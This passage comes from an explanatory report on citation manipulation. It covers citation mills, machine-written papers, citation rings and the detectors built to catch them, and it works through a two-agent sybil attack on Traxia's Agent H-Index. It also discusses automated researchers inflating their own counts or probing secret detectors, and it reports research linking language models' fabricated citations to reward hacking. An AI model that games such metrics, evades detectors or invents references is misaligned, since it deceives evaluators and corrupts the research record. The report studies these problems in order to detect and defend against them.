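Ibrahim and colleagues also tested how hard it is to create a profile from nothing. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news by an invented author at an invented university. The papers cited only one another, so that no real scientist would benefit. The team could not create an account on arXiv, the main preprint server in physics and computer science, which requires new users to have a recognised institutional email address or an endorsement from an existing user. Two other preprint servers, Authorea and OSF, accepted the papers after two days of moderation. ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, accepted them immediately.

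Google Scholar credited the invented author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, exactly what the formulas above give for a complete ring of 20 papers. Some of the references were to other papers by the author that did not exist, and Google Scholar included and counted those too. The profile ranked 36th among researchers who listed fake news as an interest. Authorea deleted the account and its papers after two weeks, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar, where they could no longer be checked against the papers they came from.

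One of the five suspicious authors had received many citations from papers on a single ResearchGate account. The team traced the account to a website that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The site was a citation mill, a paid service that plants citations to a client's papers in other documents, and it sold 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. Posing as the invented author, the team bought 50 citations and supplied ten of the machine-written papers for the mill to cite.

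The 50 citations arrived in five papers, four of them within 33 days and the last after 40. None of the references in two of the papers appeared in the main text, and between 69% and 90% were missing from it in the other three. Four of the papers discussed political aspects of fake news but came from one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Several other people's work appeared in the same reference lists, which suggests that the mill fills orders for many clients at once. When the team examined everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023, they found 11 authors with a similar pattern of repeated bulk citations.

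The seller claimed to place citations in 22 peer-reviewed journals, 14 of them indexed by Scopus. If that is true, using a curated index such as Scopus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The purchase shows that the advertisement was not a scam, which earlier reports of such offers had left uncertain, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how many researchers buy citations.

### Packages for sale

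Ibrahim and colleagues had to find their seller, but others advertise openly. On 23 April 2025, a message in a WhatsApp group for paper mills and similar services offered 100 Google Scholar citations for $300, a discount of $50. Reese Richardson, who writes about scientific fraud, followed up the message in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (2025). It linked to the profile of an apparent client, whose citations rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024.

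Many of those citations came from two journals with nearly identical websites, which only Google Scholar and PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers, had listed. Richardson considered both plainly fake. One article supposedly from 2015 discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. An article on building foundations listed 25 references, ten of them works of literary criticism by one author. Richardson found 385 different articles on the two sites, with a median of around 80 references each, and about 3,000 references that appeared in more than one article. He estimated from this that the operation had served dozens of clients, possibly hundreds, but called his analysis very rough.

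The apparent client's work had also received irrelevant citations from Web of Science journals published by Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, and Taylor and Francis. Like the seller's claim about Scopus, this suggests that some mills can place citations in curated indexes, although Richardson didn't establish who had paid for these.

PhilPapers removed both journals' articles within days of his post. In 2024, Richardson helped make a cat named Larry highly cited on Google Scholar, and Google removed the cat's citations within a week of the news coverage. But by May 2025, Google had not removed citations from fake papers that he and others had identified as purchased a year earlier.

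### Machine-written papers with invented authors

Some recent cases involve papers that seem to come from language models, though nobody has traced them to a seller. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2025) describes papers that Google Scholar began recommending to the two researchers while they were working on AI and computer security. The papers looked relevant but had almost no content. They used similar phrases, described no experiments and had nearly identical reference lists. Many were dated February 2025. Typically, the first author had no other trace online and the second had an active ResearchGate profile.

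Al-Sinani and Mitchell concluded that the papers were machine-written or thrown together to inflate citation counts. They inferred machine authorship from the writing style and signs of mass production, which suggest it but don't prove it. They also acknowledged that the researcher whose scores seemed to benefit most may have had no part in it.

The researchers tested ResearchGate's checks by having ChatGPT write a paper on digital forensics and posting it under invented names. It cited at least three of the suspect papers and carried two notices that it was part of an experiment. ResearchGate did not remove it, and the suspect papers' citation counts rose within 24 hours. The experiment used one paper and no control group, so the increase could have come from other documents that cited the same papers that day. It is better evidence that a paper labelled as machine-written stayed online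 and that nobody checked whether its authors existed.

In Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, a data scientist at the University of Michigan describes a 2026 case in which she found what looked like a reworded copy of her own preprint among the papers that cited her. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, but three had the same university affiliations as the real authors. The content was much the same, but the reference list included many papers on unrelated subjects.

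She and her two co-authors looked into one of the papers that benefited, a 2025 conference submission with 91 citations. All but four came from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were on SSRN, a preprint server owned by Elsevier, and one of the co-authors quickly found the real articles that the fakes had copied. He also opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited the submission and found that none of them did, so Google Scholar seems to have counted some citations that didn't exist. SSRN removed 11 of the 15 papers for plagiarism, and removed the other four after Retraction Watch asked about them.

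Nobody knows who posted the papers. The two researchers they cited most deny any involvement, and both say they asked for papers to be taken down. One believes an impersonator was responsible. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, a reprint of the same story, calls the network a citation mill in its introduction, but nobody has found evidence of a seller or payment. The people who discovered the network also accept that somebody could use fake citations to discredit a colleague, as Labbé warned in 2010.

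### What a manufactured citation costs

Kong and colleagues give a figure of roughly $15 per paper for The AI Scientist, an automated system from 2024, so a ring of 50 papers would cost about $750. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites $2.33 per paper for another system that used GPT-4o, a model also released in 2024. At that price the ring would cost about $117. Models have changed so much since 2024 that a paper today could cost less, or more if the system spends longer on its experiments.

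| Source of citations | Price | Citations | Price per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package bought by Ibrahim and colleagues | $300 | 50 | $6.00 |
| Package advertised in 2025 | $300 | 100 | $3.00 |
| 50 papers at $15, each citing only earlier ones | $750 | 1,225 | $0.61 |
| 50 papers at $15, all citing one another | $750 | 2,450 | $0.31 |
| 50 papers at $2.33, all citing one another | $117 | 2,450 | $0.05 |

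The two packages came from different sellers, so they don't show that prices fell. The rows for rings also leave out the work of getting the papers online and indexed. The citations differ in value too, because every citation in a ring under one author's name is a self-citation that an evaluator can subtract. A mill sells citations from other people's papers, sometimes in journals. Its customers are probably paying mostly to be cited by other people, because the text costs very little.

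Text for this purpose was already easy to produce before language models. In 2010, SCIgen could generate a hundred papers at almost no cost, and the Granada group needed only half a day and a free translation tool. AI has made it easier to produce text that looks like research to someone who checks it. A specialist can see from one page that SCIgen's output is nonsense. But moderators at two servers accepted the papers that ChatGPT wrote for Ibrahim and colleagues, and the reworded preprints of 2026 described real studies. To recognise one of those as a fake, a reader would have to look up its authors, find the original or notice that the references didn't belong.

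AI may also have changed what paper mills sell. These businesses write papers and sell them to people who want to be named as authors. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, more than 400,000 suspected mill papers have appeared in the past 20 years, and the mills often cite their own papers. Customers can now have a chatbot write the paper instead. The publishers' association ALPSP suggests in *Citation manipulation is on the rise* (2026) that this may be pushing mills to offer citations, in packages of 10, 25 or 50. However, the mills that Ibrahim and colleagues and Richardson found could have started selling citations for other reasons.

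None of these cases involved an automated researcher that raised its own count, but one could probably do it cheaply. A professor who wants 50 extra papers to cite her has to write them or pay someone else to. A system that is producing 50 papers for other reasons has already spent the $750, and could add references to its own work for almost nothing. Those 50 papers would take less than five days at the speed Kong and colleagues report for FARS.

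## Can citation rings and self-citation be detected?

Manufactured citations leave patterns in the record of who cites whom. Citation mills pack many citations into a few papers, people who mass-produce papers tend to reuse reference lists, and groups formed to trade citations get few from outsiders. Software can search millions of papers for these patterns without reading the papers themselves. But honest researchers sometimes produce the same patterns, and a cheat who knows which patterns the software checks for can usually avoid producing them, though this makes cheating harder.

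### Identical reference lists on ResearchGate

One researcher found a paper on Google Scholar that carried their name but they had not written. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, traced it to a ResearchGate account whose owner did not seem to exist anywhere else, and then to four similar accounts that shared papers with it. They collected 2,988 papers from the five accounts, which cited 12,786 articles and had received 6,221 citations.

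Most of the papers dated before about 2022 looked genuine and had many authors. The team suspects the accounts uploaded them to claim co-authorship of other people's work. From 2022, the accounts posted several papers a month, mostly preprints with co-authors the team could not trace. Many of these consisted of loosely connected bullet points, and their file names differed only by a number. Erdoğan and colleagues think that roughly 1,000 of the 2,988 papers served to boost citations and that the others made the accounts look credible.

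They then searched for sets of two or more papers with exactly the same references, and found 240. For the authors whom these papers cited, they compared the citations from such groups with each author's total on ResearchGate. The highest shares included these:

| Author | Total citations | From papers with identical lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 22 | 81% |
| B | 90 | 52 | 58% |
| C | 42 | 24 | 57% |
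| D | 436 | 224 | 51% |
| E | 110 | 49 | 45% |

The author with the 81% figure has only 27 citations. Author D is a more serious case, with 224 citations from the groups and, according to the team, even more from suspicious papers they had not yet collected.

To see how unusual this was, Erdoğan and colleagues ran the same search on almost 35,000 papers in high-energy physics. They found more groups in total (309), but about 0.9 per 100 papers, compared with 8 per 100 in the ResearchGate collection. Most of the physics groups were also very small, and many were probably not real matches. The physics dataset leaves out references to papers it doesn't contain, so two papers with quite different reference lists can look identical if they share the one or two references that remain.

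The ResearchGate data have a similar fault. The site loads its reference lists piece by piece, and the team captured only about a quarter of the references and citations. The team says it may have missed suspicious references as a result, but the gaps could also have made some lists look identical when their missing parts differed. Such gaps could explain a match on two captured references but are unlikely to explain a match on 30.

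The team also started from accounts they already suspected, so their figures don't show how common the practice is on ResearchGate or who bought citations. Erdoğan and colleagues warn that anyone in these groups could have bought them, but that some authors may be there only to make the reference lists look natural.

### Citations concentrated in a few papers

Self-citation is fairly easy to count, although variant spellings and shared names cause some confusion. Citations that an author has extracted from other people are harder to recognise. A referee may demand them in return for a favourable review, or an editor may add them to a paper after accepting it. Wren and Georgescu (2022), in *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*, looked for signs of such citations among 20,803 active biomedical authors with at least 100 papers each.

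Most papers that cite an author they don't include cite her once or twice. Papers that cite her more often become rarer in a regular way, close to a power law. An author who repeatedly gets others to add ten references at a time will have too many papers at the high end. Wren and Georgescu measured this with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If n papers by other people cite an author, and paper i cites her xᵢ times, then

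G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) ÷ (2 × n² × average x)

The Gini index, G, is 0 if every paper cites her equally often, and it approaches 1 if nearly all her citations come from one paper out of many. If 90 papers cite her once each and ten papers cite her ten times each, those ten are 10% of the papers but supply 100 of her 190 citations, or 53%. When papers fall into only two groups by how often they cite her, G is the difference between the two shares, here 0.43.

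The index agreed well with several other warning signs, such as long runs of consecutive references to one person or many citations from a single journal. Wren and Georgescu also counted papers that cited the same outsider at least 17 times. Only about one in 3,900 papers that cited an outsider did this, and 82% of the authors in the sample had never received that many citations from one paper.

At a cutoff meant to keep false alarms to about 5%, 81 authors (0.4%) had abnormal Gini scores. At 10%, 231 did (1.1%). A false alarm here is an author whose score belongs to the normal distribution, so the cutoffs don't measure how many of the other flagged authors had an innocent reason for an abnormal score. Wren and Georgescu also estimated that about 16% of authors had manipulated reference lists at least occasionally. They fitted a bell curve to the lower half of the scores and attributed the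 excess in the upper half to manipulation. This method works only if scores would be symmetrical without manipulation, which nobody has established, so the 16% estimate is much less reliable than the count of extreme cases.

The author with the highest score had received at least 17 citations from each of 73 papers, 72 of them in one journal. Hundreds of articles cited long blocks of the second-ranked author's papers, using the same stock phrases to introduce them, and a referee's report published online had asked for 147 citations, nearly all to him. Later, a journal he edited found that he had coerced authors into citing him.

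Authors whose references were at least 18% self-citations were also much more likely to have abnormal patterns in the citations they received from others. Wren and Georgescu suggest that people who cite themselves heavily may be more willing to coerce others into citing them. Some may instead work in small fields, where the few specialists have to cite one another often.

The Gini index depends on a contrast between ordinary citations and bulk ones. An author cited only by 45 papers, 45 times each, would score zero because every paper cites her equally often. The researchers Wren and Georgescu studied had long publication records, so most of them probably had enough ordinary citations for the contrast to show. A newly created author, human or automated, might not have enough.

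### Journals that cite one another too much

Journals are also scored by citations. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. A citation cartel is a group of journals that raise one another's impact factors. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) presents CIDRE, an algorithm designed to find such groups.

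The difficulty is that journals in the same field cite one another heavily for good reasons. CIDRE therefore estimates how many citations journal A would normally give journal B:

expected citations = A's share of the citations its field gives × B's share of the citations its field receives × citations from A's field to B's field

Suppose journals A and B belong to a field whose journals cite one another 80,000 times in a year. If A makes 1% of the field's outgoing citations and B receives 0.5% of its incoming ones, the expected number of citations from A to B is 0.01 × 0.005 × 80,000 = 4. Sixty would be far too many to be due to chance.

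CIDRE keeps only the links that are improbably strong and aimed mainly at papers from the previous two years, the ones that affect the impact factor. It then keeps a journal only if it gives at least 15% of its citations to the remaining journals through these links, or receives at least 15% from them. Each removal changes the percentages for the other journals, so CIDRE repeats this step until no more drop out. The remaining journals form groups whose members give or receive excessive citations within the group.

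Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019. They compared these groups with 22 groups of journals that Journal Citation Reports, the annual ranking that publishes impact factors, had suspended for citing one another excessively. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, ten of them before the suspension. Standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none.

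Missing data explained some of the failures. In one case, the suspicious citations came from two papers that journals had since retracted and that were missing from the database. When the researchers added the papers, CIDRE found the group. Other detectors would also miss deleted papers, even where their citations still count, as on Google Scholar.

### What a stricter threshold costs a cheat

Wren and Georgescu suggest limiting how many citations to one author a single paper can contribute to a score. A detector that flags any paper above some number has a similar effect, because a careful cheat will stay below it. She can still buy or write as many citations as before, but she has to spread them over more papers:

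cost per citation = cost of a paper ÷ citations it can safely carry

The researcher whom 45 papers cited 45 times each received 2,025 citations. At five per paper, the same total takes 405 papers. With the two prices from the previous section, $15 and $2.33 a paper, the costs are as follows:

| Citations to the author per paper | Papers needed | At $15 each | At $2.33 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | $675 | $105 |
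| 5 | 405 | $6,075 | $944 |
| 1 | 2,025 | $30,375 | $4,718 |

Lowering the limit from 45 citations per paper to five multiplies the price of each citation by nine, but the cheaper papers cut that price to about a sixth, which cancels most of the increase. With the cheaper system, each citation then costs 47 cents, while the mills in the previous section charged $3 to $6. At the speed reported for FARS, producing 405 papers would take less than six weeks.

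A cheat can avoid repeated reference lists in the same way. If every paper cites the same 20 works, Erdoğan and colleagues' search will find the group immediately. If each paper picks 20 works at random from a pool of 100, two papers will share only four references on average, which is unremarkable for papers on the same subject. The cheat then needs five times as many papers to give each work the same number of citations.

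These calculations leave out the difficulty of getting papers into an index. This matters little for Google Scholar, but 405 papers in journals that Scopus covers would each have to be accepted by an editor, and making text easier to generate does little to help with that. Thresholds therefore deter more cheating in curated indexes. Penalties also deter some people, but an invented author has no career to lose, and a real beneficiary can say that somebody else planted the citations.

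Publishing a detector also helps people evade it. Kojaku and colleagues released CIDRE's code, so a cartel could run it on its own citations and stop just short of the threshold. Journal Citation Reports keeps its exact method private. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes, or outside information about who is malicious. An automated researcher may soon work out a secret method by posting thousands of papers and seeing which citations survive.

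### An h-index for AI agents

A platform can also discount suspicious citations automatically instead of flagging them for people to check. Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, describes a planned publishing platform where AI agents would post papers, review one another's work and build reputations. Each agent would have an Agent H-Index, which would decide its rank and some of its privileges. Dogah notes that agents could automate self-citation on a large scale, so the index discounts it:

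weighted citations = citations from others + 0.1 × citations from the same agent or owner

Two agents have the same owner if they are registered under the same ORCID, an identifier researchers can get for free. The Agent H-Index is an ordinary h-index calculated from weighted citation counts.

The discount works well against a lone agent. When one agent writes 50 papers that all cite each other, the discount reduces each paper's 49 citations to 4.9, so the index falls from 49 to 4.

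Suppose next that the operator registers a second agent under an apparently unrelated owner and has it write another 50 papers. Every paper cites all the others in both sets. Each paper then receives 49 discounted citations from its own set and 50 at full weight from the other, for a weighted total of 4.9 + 50 = 54.9. Each agent has 50 papers with weighted totals above 50, so each has an index of 50. By doubling the number of papers, the operator has raised the index from 4 to 50.

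This assumes that papers can cite others written later, whereas Dogah describes a citation record with no loops. That rule doesn't help much, because the operator can post the first agent's 50 papers and then have the second agent's 50 papers cite all of them. The first agent still gets an index of 50, and the second keeps its 4.

Dogah lists fake citation networks among the threats to the platform and says the discount and the ORCID requirement mitigate them. He concedes that someone who registers an agent with a false history and a dishonest guarantor might go undetected. But two colleagues with genuine ORCIDs could carry out the attack above without a false history. Traxia would also put each paper through several rounds of review, ending with a human decision, and this would probably slow an attacker more than the discount would. So far the platform is a specification with a partial prototype,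 and Dogah reports no tests of it.

### Why no neutral formula is safe

A discount smaller than 0.1 would not solve the problem, because citations from the second agent are not discounted. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of reputation measures cannot resist Sybil identities, which look separate but belong to one party.

They treated a reputation system as a network in which each link records how much one member trusts another. For citations, the members are authors or agents, and the links are citations. A measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the members changes nobody's score. Citation totals, the h-index and PageRank are all symmetric. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked.

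An attacker can create extra identities, link them to one another however she likes, and divide the links she receives from other people among them. She cannot increase the total she receives from other people. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, distinguishes two standards that a measure might meet:

- **Value-sybilproof:** none of the attacker's identities can get a higher score than she had alone.
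- **Rank-sybilproof:** none of her identities can catch up with a member who used to be ahead of her.

The theorem is that no symmetric measure is rank-sybilproof, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score. The proof's basic idea is to copy the whole network. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers and its leading author has an h-index of 60. An attacker with a much lower score creates 1,000 papers under invented names and reproduces the field's pattern of citations exactly, including an invented author in the leader's position. A symmetric measure depends only on the pattern of citations, so it must give the real leader and the invented one the same score. The attacker now controls an identity that ties with someone who used to rank above her. At $15 a paper, the copy would cost $15,000.

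Copying an entire literature would be impractical for a large field, but Loiseau also reports a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric measure fails on some network even if the attacker may add only one identity. The theorem doesn't imply that an attack will work on every network, or that it will be easy where it does work.

The Gini index, CIDRE and the search for identical reference lists all use only the pattern of citations, so they could not distinguish an honest field from a fake one that copied its pattern perfectly. An evaluator would need other information to tell them apart, such as whether the authors exist or whether the experiments took place.

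### Starting from trusted sources

Measures that treat some members differently from the start can avoid the theorem. For example, an evaluator might choose a set of authors she trusts and measure how much of their trust reaches everyone else. In the max-flow method, trust flows along links, and each link has a limited capacity. A member's score is the largest flow that can reach her from the trusted authors.

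If links from honest authors to an attacker can carry ten units in total, none of her identities can receive more than ten, however many she creates behind those links. Max-flow is therefore value-sybilproof. The 100 papers that Labbé wrote as Ike Antkare would have scored zero because no trusted author cited them.

However, max-flow isn't rank-sybilproof. Suppose an attacker has a score of 10 and a rival has 13, of which 8 flow through the attacker's citations to the rival's work. The attacker can split into two identities, one that receives all the citations to her work and another that makes all her citations to others. No trust reaches the second identity, so it has none to pass on. The rival drops to 5, and the attacker moves ahead with her score still at 10. According to Loiseau, PathRank, which ranks members by their best path from the trusted source, meets both standards.

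Neither standard limits how much an attacker's identities can score when added together. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this total can keep growing under max-flow. The attacker with ten units could pass them along a chain of 20 identities, each of which would score ten, for a total of 200. This wouldn't help her win a prize for the best author, but it would get her 20 grants if a funder gave one to everyone who scored at least ten.

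The evaluator also has to choose the trusted sources, and a subject that the chosen authors ignore will score poorly however good its research is. Newcomers score nothing until somebody in the trusted part of the network cites them. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a similar burden in online communities, where newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment because anyone can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name. An honest new automated researcher would be in the same position.

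Anchoring a score to trusted sources limits the damage each bought link can do, but it also makes each one more valuable, which gives paper mills more reason to corrupt those sources. Some mills appear able to place references in established journals, so they could sell the links that an anchored score counts.

### False alarms

Some of the groups that CIDRE found had innocent explanations. Two crystallography journals cited one paper in a third journal 594 times because their authors used the software it described and the journals required them to cite it. In another group, a literary journal had published an annual bibliography whose reference list took up 40 of its 42 pages. Without the bibliography's citations, the impact factors of seven other journals would have fallen by at least 57%, an effect as large as a cartel's might be.

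Other cases are hard to classify. Two surgery journals required case reports to cite a guideline, and the third journal that had published it received 483 citations from them in one year. Reporting guidelines are useful, but this one's author was an executive editor of both the journal that published it and one of the journals that required the citation. Among the authors with the highest Gini scores in PubMed, two cited each other extensively in papers they had not written together. They worked at the same institution on the same subject, and Wren and Georgescu could not tell whether the two were trading citations or just closely involved in each other's research.

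False alarms are a particular problem when cheating is rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 authors cheat, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of honest authors. It will flag 800 cheats and 1,980 honest authors, so fewer than three in ten flagged authors will have cheated. Kojaku and colleagues therefore say that CIDRE should support expert judgement and not make decisions automatically.

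Few studies have checked how often their detectors are right. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (Liu, Xu and Huang, 2026) is an exception. It tests a method for finding cases where authors take material from one paper but cite only the older work behind it. Three experts reviewed 100 of the flagged records and confirmed 85. If that rate holds for all 6,165 flagged records, more than 900 are mistakes. Citation rings may be easier or harder to recognise, but 85% would be a poor basis for penalising anyone without a closer look.

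These checks could flag automated researchers that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers on one problem in ten days, and each properly cites the five earlier papers it builds on most. The papers would then have 485 citations among them before human readers had much time to read any. Nearly all the agent's citations would be self-citations from a closed group, as in a citation ring. If the agent ran ten versions of the same experiment and reported each separately, the reports might also have identical reference lists, which Erdoğan and colleagues reasonably treat as suspicious in human work.

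A discount like Traxia's would penalise this agent as heavily as a ring. It would also reduce the score of a laboratory that registered 20 agents under one supervisor's ORCID and had them check and extend one another's results. The laboratory could avoid the discount by registering the agents under different people, but a cheat would do the same. To tell the laboratory from a cheat, an evaluator would have to read some of the papers and see whether the later ones actually used the earlier ones.

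## Can citations be distorted when nobody is cheating?

Citation counts can also mislead when no author is trying to raise anyone's score. Researchers now use AI to write papers faster and to find work to cite, and both change who gets cited.

### Citations from a template

Peter Degen investigated why a 2017 paper by his supervisor had suddenly begun collecting far too many citations. *Paper mill or paper mine?*, a preprint that appears to come from that investigation, describes a surge of citations to one of the team's papers on Bayesian age-period-cohort models, a statistical method for projecting disease rates. The new citations came from authors at Chinese institutions who were analysing the Global Burden of Disease Study, a public health database.

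Papers of this kind can follow a formula. The author picks a disease and a country, downloads the figures, runs a standard program that projects them forward, and cites the paper behind the program. Another author does the same for a different disease. Each citation is accurate and, unlike most citations, records actual use of a method. But nobody had to compare the method with its rivals or decide whether it suited the question. If 500 people use a software package that applies the method by default, the method gains 500 citations from one decision by the package's designer.

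The team looked for signs of a paper mill by checking 713 articles for the version of R (a statistical programming language), the availability of code and data, and any declared use of AI, and by comparing the figures in 180 articles. The results pointed to independent authors with shared resources rather than one particular mill. A possible source is a Guangzhou company's software, which combines AI writing tools with R packages for mass-producing articles from public databases. More than 99% of the authors had not published their code, so the team could not tell who had used the software. AI's part in the surge is therefore plausible but unproven. Detectors that look for bulk citations would probably miss a surge like this, because each paper needs to cite the method only once.

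Language models also seem to increase output more generally. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 *Science* study by Kusumegi and colleagues as evidence that researchers who use these models produce more papers. Mathijs De Vaan, who worked on both studies, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that poor writing used to go with poorer research. In papers written with language models, the relationship reverses, and polished, complex prose often accompanies work that journals and conferences do not accept.

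Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, although the growth of AI as a field must explain much of that. More papers mean more citations, and the extra citations go to whatever the fast-growing kinds of paper happen to cite.

### Surveys that may cite one another

Survey papers, which summarise the research on a topic, are especially easy to write with a language model, and they cite many papers. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compares the large number of such surveys to an attack that overwhelms a website with requests. Lin, Shan and colleagues collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "review". The number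 grew every year, and faster from about 2022. An AI-text detector also gave the later surveys higher scores, though such detectors make mistakes.

Lin and colleagues worry that machine-written surveys will gain citations because they are easy to find, and might then start to cite one another. They did not measure whether this has happened. If it did, the citations would add up as they do in a citation ring, even with no agreement between authors. For example, if 20 surveys of one topic appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, as a thorough survey should, they produce 190 citations among themselves.

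Lin and colleagues found that, among ten recent surveys of one machine-learning topic, any two shared 60–70% of their references on average. They consider this higher than one would expect from independent searches, but they do not report the overlap between older surveys, and any two good surveys of a topic should share its standard works. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 50 surveys of language models and generative AI, which had about 110 references each. Ten surveys of that length contain about 1,100 citations, and a paper that appears in all ten gains ten citations even if every author started from the same machine-made reading list. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section has required surveys to pass peer review before it accepts them (Ma, 2026, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*).

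### References to papers that do not exist

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Language models produce them when they are asked for sources and generate a plausible title instead of finding a real one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and checked 69,557 citations. When the prompt did not ask for references, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, so all the fabrication came in reply to requests for sources.

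Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, may make models fabricate more citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models before and after post-training and found that the rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, and not whether the works existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that rewarding models for looking well sourced is a possible but unproven cause, since models simply following the request for citations could produce the same results.

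Columbia University researchers audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers to measure how many fabricated references reach publication. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the audit, which appeared in *The Lancet*. The papers came from PubMed Central, an open-access archive, between January 2023 and February 2026. For each reference with an identifying number, software fetched the record under that number and compared it with the reference. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched four databases for the remaining works and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them contained the work.

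The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The Columbia team flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. Its system's precision was 91%, so if that holds for the whole set, some 360 of the flagged references are real. Most of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two flagged references, which fits carelessness better than fraud. However, the team also found patterns typical of paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references.

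Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of fabricated references without deciding which individual ones were fabricated. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN and PubMed Central, and searched for each title in two large databases. They removed references to non-academic sources, repaired titles that the software had misread, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some references had always failed such a search for ordinary reasons, so the team counted only the failures above the rate seen before language models came into wide use.

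By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. They call this conservative because their method misses references that attach a real title to the wrong authors or journal. But the estimate could be too high if authors have begun to cite more real work that the databases don't cover.

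The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that journals had left in 85.3% of the fabricated references.

### How far to trust the detectors

The two large audits found very different rates of references to papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found about one in 370 references in PubMed Central. The Columbia figures for the end of 2025 work out at roughly one in 7,600 of the references checked, about a twentieth of that rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the Columbia team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers. This probably explains much of the gap, because a paper that doesn't exist will often have no identifier.

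Estimates for a single conference also differ. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and, after staff checks, reported 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, about 1%, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). The Decoder points out that the company was also promoting a new citation checker. But *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Russinovich and colleagues in which roughly 5% of papers from NeurIPS and a security conference had at least two likely fabrications. GPTZero's figure may therefore be too low, even though the company had a commercial interest in a high one.

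Other detectors overstate the problem. İlter reports that 17% of the 5,514 citations in his 50 surveys were "phantoms" that his software could not trace. He attributes 78.5% of these to errors in extracting text from PDFs and 16.4% to dead or wrong identifiers. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, looked entirely invented. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, an automatic title search found no match for 239 of 904 candidate references, but the researchers called a reference fabricated only after repeated manual searches and proof that its details were false.

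AI judges can fail in a similar way. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check whether citations were real. Partway through the study, its searches became less reliable, and it began to mark real works as fabricated because it could not find them. He judged some of the citations again, and he treats the fabrication rates from the affected period as upper limits.

The direction of the trend is much less disputed. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked by hand every flagged reference in papers from four computing conferences. They found no references to nonexistent titles in 2021 but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 affected papers from a group of language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. In the Netherlands, the share of articles with nonexistent references has risen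 sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

The rise in invented references may not last. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a whole reference, and they expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau by late 2025, but their data may not yet reflect newer models, because papers appear months after they are written and many authors may use older or cheaper tools.

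### When a fabricated reference adds to a real count

A fabricated reference raises a real author's count only if an index links it to that author. If a model invents both the title and the authors, no real author gains a citation. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in genuine ones to match an existing author's profile.

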